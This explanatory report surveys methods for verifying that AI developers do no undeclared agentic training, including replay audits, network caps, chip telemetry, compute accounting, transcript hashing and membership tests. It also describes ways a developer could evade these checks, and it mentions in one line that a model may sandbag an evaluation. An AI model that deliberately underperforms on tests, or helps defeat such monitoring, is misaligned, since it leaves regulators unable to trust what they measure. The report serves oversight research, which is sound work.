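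If the developer and the checker make their arithmetic fully repeatable, the checker can replay training steps without allowing for rounding differences. Xia and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. They planted two false reports and a skipped update in the records, sealed the records, and then drew ten steps at random to check. The audit passed seven of the ten before stopping at step 35, where the record showed no change to the weights but the replay produced one. Separate checks aimed at the other two violations caught both.

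Random checks often miss rare violations. If a checker picks ten of a job's 200 steps at random, the chance of catching a single false step is 5%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten false steps is 41%. Sustained agentic training would be easier to find. If 400 of a job's 2,000 updates were falsely recorded, ten random picks would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. Xia and colleagues also tried picking steps with unusual figures more often. This cut audit time by half or more when the violation was an altered step size, but increased it by 38% when the violation was a skipped update, which barely affected the figures.

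Jin and colleagues accept small numerical differences instead, and replay small blocks of the model inside an enclave, so a customer can check a company's fine-tuning without seeing the weights. The records are large. For a model with 14 billion parameters, they took 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens in a way that lets anyone repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get identical results, even on a different make of chip. A single hash represents the whole run. Repeating the run on one machine would take too long, so they plan to have many volunteers check a few steps each. If the volunteers cover every step, they can rule out even a few secret training examples. But the developers had to publish all their data and regular checkpoints, which a commercial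 developer would probably refuse to do.

### Proving a training step in secret

A zero-knowledge proof could protect those secrets, because it shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the numbers involved. Existing proofs are very slow for language models. Ong and colleagues calculated that one system would need about 23 days to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had computed a 2,000-token answer correctly.

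Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can make such proofs practical for frontier training by checking random samples of the work. Their proposal has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash covering the model's design, its starting weights and its dataset.
2. During training, the graphics processors hash intermediate results from every layer, and an independent device hashes the traffic between servers.
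3. An auditor picks a training step at random, and some of the numbers computed in it.
4. The developer repeats that step from stored weights and proves that the chosen numbers follow from the published hashes and the declared recipe.

If 1% of the numbers in a calculation are wrong and the auditor checks 4,605 of the numbers at random, the chance of missing every error is 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer of a training run that costs $100 million would spend an extra $2 million to $10 million, mostly on making the arithmetic repeatable. Their estimate may be too low, because Xia and colleagues measured a larger slowdown from repeatable arithmetic on a much smaller job.

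The complete system has not been built. The proposal reports that repeatable arithmetic slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight graphics processors. But no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, for a full language model in the number formats that graphics processors use. The proposal calls this its riskiest milestone and aims first for a model with one million parameters. If that fails, the protocol will need a new design. If everything goes well, a deployable proof of concept would take about three years.

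| Method | Largest language model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training computation for the checker, before any retraining |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion in a full audit; 14 billion in a replay test | 13–50% more training time at 7 billion parameters |
| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion | 11–36% more training time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About five times the usual cost of training |
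| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | No complete test; estimates for 405 billion | 2–10% of training cost for the developer, plus the proofs |

The zero-knowledge proposal would let a developer commit in advance to a training job with no reinforcement learning phase, and the proofs would enforce that commitment. This would suit a tool-only regime well. But the first version covers only pretraining, so it could not yet check the later training of a lawful tool. The commitment would also apply only to the job the developer declared.

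### Training jobs that nobody declared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between verifying that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. Training records help only with the declared uses. Suppose a developer trains a tool model lawfully and keeps perfect records. An engineer then copies the final checkpoint to another cluster and gives it 1,000 undeclared updates of agentic reinforcement learning. An inspector could replay every step of the declared job and find nothing wrong.

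A regulator could reduce the harm by requiring every model on sale to match the last hash in a complete training record. The developer could not sell the agent under the tool's record, because the agent's weights have a different hash. But the developer could still use the agent internally or have it write training data for a lawful model.

The record also has to cover all of a model's training, including any done by another developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss had extensive agentic training before its release. A company could download it, fine-tune it on lawful data, and present a record showing only lawful training, even though the model it sold had already been trained as an agent. The regulator would need a record for the original model too, or a list of approved starting models. Small developers who cannot afford to pretrain a model would depend on that list.

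To show that no undeclared job took place, inspectors would have to account for what all the developer's chips were doing.

### Matching transcripts to the training set

Even when a job is declared, replaying it doesn't show where the data came from. A checker can exactly reproduce a training step on a batch of agentic transcripts that the developer has mislabelled as programming tutorials. The update rule depends on such labels being accurate.

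A regulator could require developers to label every item in a training set with its source, such as a web page, a licensed book, a contractor or a particular model checkpoint. The environment software would hash each transcript when a run ends and send the hash to the inspector, who would look for the same hashes in the training set without needing to read any of the text. Proof-of-training-data already requires a hash for every training item, and replaying random training steps would help confirm that the developer trained on the set it declared.

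Hashes of whole transcripts would catch honest mistakes but not edited copies. For those, the software could hash every overlapping passage of, say, 50 tokens. If someone changes a fraction c of the tokens at random, the share of passages of length L that survive is

(1 − c)^L

Changing 1% of the tokens leaves 61% of the 50-token passages intact. Changing 10% leaves only 0.5% intact, but that is still about 100 matching passages in a 20,000-token transcript. If the passages were ten tokens long, 35% would stay intact after a 10% change.

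Shorter passages also produce more accidental matches, since the same error messages and commands appear in thousands of unrelated files. Coding agents read public source code too, and lawful training sets often contain the same code. The software should therefore hash only what the model wrote, and the inspector should ignore passages that are common elsewhere. A long match that remains after this filtering would be strong evidence that the developer trained on the transcript.

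Paraphrase weakens the match much more than random edits do. A language model can reword every explanation in a transcript, leaving little of the prose intact. Commands are harder to reword because they still have to work, but the model can rename files and variables or reorder some steps. An inspector could remove the names and compare the sequences of commands. But two agents that fix the same bug may take the same steps, so such a match would justify only a closer look.

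Distillation trains a student model on examples written by a teacher model, as in the case of Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0. Those examples need not share any passages with the agentic transcripts the teacher was trained on, so distillation can entirely remove the match between those transcripts and the student's training data.

In such cases the inspector has to rely on the source label, which should name the checkpoint that wrote each example. That checkpoint should have its own training record. The inspector could test the label by recomputing the text, as Karvonen and colleagues do to check a provider's output. If the lawful tool model wrote an example, it should choose nearly all the same tokens when given the same prompt and seed. Text from a different model should produce many more mismatches. For this test, the developer would have to keep the prompts, seeds and unedited output for all its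 synthetic data.

No one can recompute text that a person wrote, so a dishonest developer would do best to label its agentic examples as contractors' work. The inspector would have to check those labels against contracts and payments, and interview some of the supposed writers. Runs that the developer never logged would leave no fingerprints to match.

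## What chip and network measurements can show

A run that nobody logged still occupies chips, draws electricity and usually sends data over a network. An inspector can measure all of these without relying on the developer's logs. With these measurements, an inspector can tell large training jobs from ordinary use of a model much more reliably than agentic training from agentic tests, because agentic training consists mostly of running the model.

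### Why training needs a faster network

Developers usually train a large model on many machines. Each group of machines holds a copy of the model and calculates gradients from its own share of the data. The groups must combine their gradients before each update, or the copies would drift apart. Inference, which means running a model without changing it, needs no such exchange because each copy can handle its requests independently.

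Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic between groups of machines for training and running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients fill about 1.3 terabytes, so a group that sends and receives them every 10 seconds moves more than 260 gigabytes per second. When 72 chips run the model for users, they generate at most about 720,000 tokens, or 1.4 megabytes, per second. Training therefore needs well over 100,000 times as much traffic between groups.

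An inspector could use this gap by capping the speed of the links. In a project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI, Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype from two machines with two A100 chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the machines in one comparison and 2 to 3 in others. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation peaked at around 700. They propose a cap of 1 megabyte per second. One of their training runs moved over 10 terabytes, which would take almost four months at that speed. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeds the cap, so it would need an exception.

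They also tried DiLoCo, in which each machine trains alone for hundreds of steps before the machines combine their results. This cut the traffic about a hundredfold, but the remaining bursts still set off the alarm.

The prototype was small, and its monitoring software ran on the developer's machines, so a dishonest developer could have made it report false figures. The cap also does not restrict training inside a single group of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and slow links to the outside. The reinforcement learning jobs in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used 24 chips each, 8 for the trainer and 16 for producing runs. A job of that size would fit inside one such group, so its gradients would never cross the slow links.

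Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that the cap may not work at all for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning combines a lot of inference with a little training. They leave that question to future work.

### Recognising training from a chip's behaviour

Chips also behave differently in training. Calculating gradients takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much energy as processing it in inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used this and other differences to build a classifier that works without access to the model or the data. Once a second, it reads nine counters that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use.

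The researchers collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, such as video processing, on nine chip models. Their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time. It relies on how the readings change over time, because a single snapshot can mislead. In a separate check, 101 of 286 set-ups that involved no training had the same ratio of computation to memory traffic as training does. Accuracy fell when the researchers disguised the training, to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises that were new to the classifier.

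About 3% of the readings from other work set off a false alarm. With 10,000 chips all serving customers, that rate would mean about 300 false alarms at any moment, so an inspector would have to wait for alarms that persist or appear on many connected chips at once.

Rahman and Tajdari tested only single machines with up to eight chips, and their result holds only if the developer cannot falsify the counters. Ordinary chips do not guarantee this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that signs statements about what the chip did, but such chips do not exist yet.

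For a tool-only regime, a more basic problem is that distinguishing training from inference does not establish whether the work is lawful. A chip that the classifier correctly flags as training may be training a lawful tool. A chip that produces runs for agentic reinforcement learning is doing inference, and the classifier would probably label it that way, though nobody has tested this because the researchers' list of workloads includes no reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies calculate no gradients, so they would not show the extra energy use at all.

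### Most of agentic training is inference

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of work can happen far apart. It describes training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using a central trainer and a changing set of machines that outside contributors offered over the internet. Some contributors could take part with consumer graphics cards.

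The trainer took an average of 14 minutes to send its latest weights, 62 gigabytes, to the contributors' machines. Each machine checked the hash of the weights, answered a set of mathematics and programming questions, and uploaded its answers. Other machines checked that the declared weights had produced the answers. The trainer collected 4,096 answers, used them for eight updates, and sent out new weights.

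The contributors' machines looked like a test site, except that they kept receiving weights and sending out files. Their questions needed only single answers rather than agentic runs, but agentic runs would have added only harnesses and sandboxes, which testers also use.

Producing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, or roughly 82% of the total. *SortedRL* (2026) similarly reports that runs can consume 70% of the computing resources when answers reach 16,000 tokens. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured an agentic coding job in which runs took 81.8% of the time, even though they had 32 chips and the trainer had 8. Counting only the hours when chips were busy, runs used about 95% of the chip time. A perfect classifier would label those 32 chips as inference and the other 8 as training.

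The share varies with the task. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier figures from about 70% to over 90% of the time, but measured 49% to 58% in their own tests, where the model wrote shorter answers. The share may also fall as methods change. *psRL* (2026) argues that newer agentic methods, which cut runs into overlapping pieces or branch them like a tree, undermine the assumption that runs are the main bottleneck.

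An inspector also cannot rule out a cluster just because it serves customers. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, produced training runs on chips that were also answering users, because a serving workload in their tests used only 19% of the chips' computing capacity on average. They note that producing runs and answering users "are both inference workloads". According to Zhu and colleagues, several developers, including Prime Intellect and the makers of Kimi, already produce runs on spare or idle machines. The chips involved in agentic training can therefore change from hour to hour.

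### What still crosses the network

The delivery of new weights and the return of transcripts both leave traces on a network, but of very different sizes.

At 1 megabyte per second, INTELLECT-2's 62 gigabytes of weights would take about 17 hours to arrive instead of 14 minutes, so capping bandwidth between the trainer and the other machines at that rate would have slowed the job severely. A cap would slow newer software less. Gao and colleagues found that over 95% of the weights did not change from one delivery to the next, so they send only the ones that did. An inspector who looks for repeated transfers the size of the whole model could miss these smaller transfers.

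The transcripts of the 1,024 20,000-token runs for one update take up about 41 megabytes at two bytes per token, roughly 1/1,500 the size of INTELLECT-2's weights. Ordinary traffic could easily hide that amount.

Training some models requires larger records. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its parts, called experts. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes keeping the choice of experts the same in the runs and in training, and the Instella-MoE developers record each choice so that the trainer can repeat it. In a hypothetical model with 48 layers that picks 8 experts in each, this adds 384 numbers per token. At one byte per number, a 20,000-token transcript would grow from 40 kilobytes to almost 8 megabytes. Testers seldom need these records, so an outflow of this size would suggest training. But someone who wants to recompute the model's output later might store them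 too, and many models have no experts, so training them would not produce these records.

Since lawful tests of every checkpoint also involve repeated deliveries of weights, the traffic to look for is a repeated exchange in both directions.

If a developer tests and trains on separate clusters, a regulator could also physically prevent that exchange by requiring a one-way optical link that carries data only from the training cluster to the test cluster. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes such links for other parts of an inspection system. Reports would leave the test cluster through a separate channel that inspectors could read. Inspectors would have to check the building for other connections and watch who carries equipment in and out, but they would no longer need to guess a job's purpose from its traffic.

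### Accounting for every chip-hour

A one-way link protects only the clusters it connects. To look for undeclared jobs elsewhere, an inspector can start from the total chip time. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors verify the entries. The developer then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

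Baker and colleagues suggest measuring chip-hours with electricity meters on each server's power supply, protected by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors could find out how much computation the declared jobs involved by analysing the code, rerunning parts of it, or reading performance counters on the chips.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its declared jobs account for 99% of that time. The other 1%, or 72,000 chip-hours, might be measurement error or undeclared work. The table compares that margin with several jobs, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training.

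| Undeclared job | Chip-hours | Share of the month's total | Fits in a 1% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a model like Llama 3.1 405B | 25 million | 350% | No |
| A training run of 10^24 operations, the treaty limit proposed by Scher and colleagues | 690,000 | 9.6% | No |
| A 24-chip job that runs all month | 17,000 | 0.24% | Yes |
| Agentic training of a 30-billion-parameter model for 1,000 updates | 11,000 | 0.15% | Yes |

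The last row is the agentic training job from earlier, with 1,024 runs per update. The updates take about 2,600 chip-hours. Chips do less useful work per second when generating text one token at a time, so the estimate assumes a tenth of the speed for producing the runs, which adds about 8,500 chip-hours. Six such jobs would fit within the margin. To rule out even one, the inspector would have to account for more than 99.8% of the chip time.

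That would be hard, because even a 1% margin is much stricter than the 30% error the European Commission accepts. Inspectors would also have to verify entries for work other than final training runs, much of it experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of spending on research computing at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

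Compute accounting is therefore useful for a treaty against very large training runs, where a violation would exceed the measurement error, but it cannot rule out agentic fine-tuning.

A developer could also hide a job with a false entry in the register, and random checks work better against this. If 0.15% of the entries are false, 2,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many chips the developer has. But inspectors must reliably recognise a false entry whenever they check one, which requires evidence of what the chips were computing.

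### Reading the traffic itself

Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, wants to collect such evidence for every piece of AI work in a data centre. He expects that totals, such as the share of computation spent on training, would not be enough to stop covert development. His working paper proposes a system based on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable:

1. A tap on the link out of a group of servers copies all the traffic and hashes it.
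2. Only the hashes go to the inspector. The developer keeps the traffic itself and may add a list of what each stretch contains.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching data.
4. At least three sets of isolated computers, each trusted by a different party, check the data against the hashes, recompute the work and test it against the rules.
5. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict and nothing else.

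This would give a tool-only regime much better evidence than traffic volumes do. If the harness is outside the group, the copied data would include the model's tool calls and the sandbox's responses, so the isolated computers could recognise agentic runs and check which weights had produced them. If the trainer's links were also tapped, the computers could search its incoming data for text from those runs. Comparing hashes alone would not reveal a match, because the taps split the traffic without regard to where a file begins or ends, so the same transcript could produce different hashes when it left one cluster and when it entered another.

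If a job's trainer, runs and sandboxes were all inside one group of chips, no transcripts would pass the tap. Cankaya's groups could hold a few hundred chips, far more than the 24 in the Instella-MoE jobs. To detect such a job, an inspector would have to notice that the chips were doing more computation than their network traffic accounted for. Cankaya's design includes this comparison, but his section on it is short and depends on other researchers' unpublished work.

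Other parts of the design are also unfinished, and nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya's cost estimate depends on how much non-text traffic enters and leaves a real AI data centre, which he does not know. He expects developers and governments to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He also asks whether a developer can explain all outgoing traffic from the incoming traffic, and whether the devices that split optical signals will work at the speeds of modern links. The parties would need an agreed way to tell cheating from a technical fault, since an inspector who treated every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

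Some of these difficulties arise because Cankaya designed the system for rival states that distrust each other's chips. A national regulator could supply and guard the isolated computers itself, and might not need three sets. It would still have to decide how small a hidden job it wanted to catch, a question Cankaya asks his readers, particularly about reinforcement learning. To catch the 11,000 chip-hour job, a regulator would need to sample far more traffic, or account for far more chip time, than if it were concerned only with pretraining.

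## Testing the finished model for signs of agentic training

A hidden agentic training job can be too small for chip measurements to reveal, and the developer's records may be missing or false. An inspector can still examine the model itself by running it on chosen tasks or comparing its weights with those of an earlier checkpoint.

### Comparing old tasks with fresh ones

Newly written tasks can serve the same purpose as a holdout set. If the inspector knows which environments a developer held, an outside evaluator can write tasks of matched difficulty that the developer has never seen. The inspector can then compare the model's success rates on the new tasks and on the developer's environments.

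Suppose the model solves 310 of 500 old tasks (62%) and 270 of 500 fresh ones (54%). The gap is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 500 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.031

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 2 to 14 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 tasks in each set, the same success rates would give an interval from −6 to 22 points, and chance could easily explain the gap.

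The fresh tasks may also be harder. The inspector can check this with a reference model trained on neither set. If the reference model scores three points lower on the fresh tasks, only five points of the gap remain unexplained. The interval for those five points would run from about −1 to 11, even if the inspector knew the difference in difficulty exactly.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *From Representation to Readout*, on a model whose training they controlled. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 640 prompts, including 64 problems from a mathematics benchmark, and held out another 64 from the same benchmark. Before training, the model's success rate was 14.1% on the benchmark problems used in training and 13.2% on the held-out ones. Afterwards the rates were 17.0% and 8.8%, a gap of 8.2 points (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9). More than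 half of the increase in the gap came from the fall on the held-out problems.

A gap can also come from pretraining. Many coding tasks are real bugs whose fixes are on the public internet, so a model may have read the solution without attempting the task. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) reports that 8 contaminated steps out of 10,000 raised the benchmark scores of models with 1 billion parameters by about 10%. If a checkpoint from before the suspected training stage already has the gap, that stage didn't cause it.

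Supervised training, in which a model imitates given answers, can also produce a gap, and reinforcement learning can leave none. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added test questions, with answers from a stronger model, to the supervised stage of a 7-billion-parameter model's training. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose by about nine points. When they instead added the questions to a short reinforcement learning stage, the average was 39.7%, not significantly different from the 40.5% without them. A developer that trains on a large and varied set of tasks will probably also improve the model on fresh tasks, which makes the gap smaller.

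### Testing whether a task was used in reinforcement learning

A membership test is meant to show whether an item was in a model's training data. Tests built for pretraining usually measure how well the model predicts the item's text, as Choi and colleagues' memorisation test does. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so it can practise a problem many times without getting better at predicting the reference solution.

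Researchers usually report a membership test's accuracy as its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random trained item above a random untrained one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Dai and colleagues found that a test based on prediction had an AUC of 0.908 after two passes of supervised training and 0.494 after a matching amount of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changed how well the model predicted the solutions, but by the same amount for trained and untrained problems.

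Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, looked for a different sign, which is that reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of ways a model solves the problems it was trained on. Their test has the model solve a problem, shows it that solution and asks for a different one. It then compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model has probably settled on an approach that training rewarded. On mathematics and logic problems, the average AUC was 0.70 for one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.64 for another. Three tests designed to detect pretraining data averaged between 0.42 and 0.53.

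Other researchers then tried different signals. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) draws 32 answers to each problem and measures how closely the most similar ones match. It tested eight models, on which Tao and colleagues' method averaged only 0.51. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) removes key information from a question and measures how the model's internal activity changes. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's success rate and token probabilities with those of its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning.

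| Test | What the inspector needs | Models tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Token probabilities | Two with 7 billion parameters | 0.64 and 0.70 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Only the model's answers | Eight, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Gwak and colleagues | Internal activity | Three released models | 0.54, 0.63 and 0.80 |
| Liu and colleagues | The earlier checkpoint, and examples of trained and untrained tasks | Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters | 0.71 to 0.84 |

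These tests miss most trained tasks when set to give few false alarms. Gwak and colleagues used a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of untrained problems. It caught 46% of the trained ones on their best model and 4% on their worst, which is no better than guessing. They had only 30 problems of each kind per model, so these rates are rough. Liu and colleagues allowed one false alarm in 1,000 and caught between 7% and 15% of trained tasks.

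An inspector can learn more by pooling many tasks, since the question is usually whether the developer trained on a whole collection. If the test's scores follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 0.70 means trained tasks score about 0.74 standard deviations higher on average. With 100 old tasks and 100 fresh ones, that difference would be about five standard errors, which is very strong evidence. At an AUC of 0.54, the inspector would need about 2,500 tasks of each kind to be equally confident.

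Pooling doesn't help if the trained and untrained tasks differ in some other way. For released models, Zhang and colleagues and Gwak and colleagues both took the untrained problems from different sources than the trained ones, so their results may partly reflect the difference in sources. A useful check is to try to tell the two sets apart using a program that reads only the tasks and doesn't use the model. Dai and colleagues included such a check in their tests for pretraining data.

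Easy tasks cause both missed detections and false alarms. Liu and colleagues found that their test was close to guessing on training problems that the model could already solve every time, because such problems teach it almost nothing. Most of their false alarms were also on easy problems, which the model had gotten better at by training on other problems. They trained the model for up to 60 passes over the data, and their test did little better than guessing early in training, so a developer that uses each task only once or twice would be harder to detect.

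None of these studies tested long agentic runs. Liu and colleagues came closest with an experiment on structured tool calls, where the AUC was about 0.70. Zhang and colleagues tested one model trained on both mathematics and programming and reached 0.80 for mathematics but 0.69 for code, perhaps because there are more ways to write a correct program.

Even a correct positive result doesn't prove that the model itself went through reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also tested a model trained to imitate the answers of a teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning, and their method identified the tasks used for imitation with an AUC of 0.76.

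### Comparing the weights before and after a training stage

If the inspector has the weights from before and after a declared stage, the share of them that changed may indicate what kind of training took place. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of published models and found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while ordinary supervised training changed 85% to 94%. If a developer declared supervised training but only a fifth of the weights had changed, the inspector would have reason to ask for an explanation.

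Researchers disagree about what causes the pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that 72% of the weights were never updated in one training run. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed the contrast with a more careful comparison. They found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training. But they call the pattern a superficial effect of where the updates fall and how computers round numbers. It largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

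*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) supports the rounding explanation. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the stored values did not change. The usual 16-bit format cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, but a typical reinforcement learning update is about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which small changes add up, but it would take about 26 updates in the same direction to change the stored weight.

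The count of changed weights therefore depends on the number format. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that each update changed less than 1% of a 30-billion-parameter model's weights in the usual format, but 2.4% in a 16-bit format with finer steps. Miahi and Belilovsky cite evidence that training entirely in 32-bit numbers removes the pattern of few weights changing. A developer could also hide this pattern by adding a short stage of lawful supervised training, which changes most of the weights.

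Supervised training can also leave most weights unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model this way on its own filtered answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and which they class as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. They conclude that few weights change when a model trains on text it might have written itself.

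That conclusion is somewhat useful to a tool-only regime, because imitating a model's own successful agentic runs is forbidden too. But lawful reinforcement learning on single-step tasks could produce the same pattern. The location of the changed weights doesn't distinguish agentic tasks from single-step ones well, since Zhu and colleagues found that five training runs from the same starting model changed many of the same weights despite using different data and methods. Evolution strategies move the weights much farther than GRPO does, so they might look more like supervised training. A suspicious number of changed weights is a good reason to replay part of the declared job, but it doesn't prove a violation.

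### Marker strings in tasks

A canary is a unique string that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training. A model that writes the string without being shown it has probably memorised some of that material. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canaries depend on developers' cooperation. A developer that wants to train on the tasks can delete the string first.

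*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, puts the same 28-character canary in its public files and in every item of a private set. Its maintainers search a model's transcripts for the exact string, then for close matches. If the string appears, the model may have trained only on the public files. The maintainers would infer a leak of the private set only if the developer had never had access to the public files, which is hard to establish when they are on the open internet. A different canary for each set, or for each organisation that receives the tasks, would make the source clearer.

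The search for close matches also needs a strict threshold. The string's first 22 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens, so a model that had never seen the string could guess 79% of it.

If a model reproduces a canary string that wasn't in the prompt or in a file it read during the test, it trained on text containing that string, but it didn't necessarily practise the task. Failure to reproduce the canary is even weaker evidence about training, because reinforcement learning makes the tokens a model wrote more or less likely, and the canary is in the task text, which the model only read. A developer could therefore train a model on a million attempts at tasks containing the canary without teaching the model to repeat it.

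### Why agentic skill is not proof

The model's skill as an agent is the easiest thing for an inspector to measure. A high score doesn't establish a violation of the update rule, because the model may have gained that skill in other ways.

A high score doesn't prove agentic training, because the model could have gained the skill in other ways. Ordinary text contains software manuals, bug reports and records of people solving problems one command at a time. A developer can also hire people to write demonstrations, or train the model on another model's transcripts. Wang and colleagues raised a model's average score on exam questions by about 11 points through supervised training on a stronger model's answers, with no reinforcement learning and no test questions in the data. Golubev and colleagues got a similar kind of gain on coding tasks by imitation. A developer might also train on agentic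 transcripts by accident if other people have published them online. A low score doesn't rule out agentic training either, since the model may be sandbagging.

A sudden jump in skill can be better evidence of agentic training than the skill level itself. Suppose a model's success rate on new agentic tasks rises from 10% to 40% during a stage that the developer declared as training on customer-service answers. The inspector could train a copy of the earlier checkpoint on the declared data and see whether it improves as much. If the copy stays near 10%, the declared data probably doesn't explain the 30-point gain, and the developer would have to account for it.
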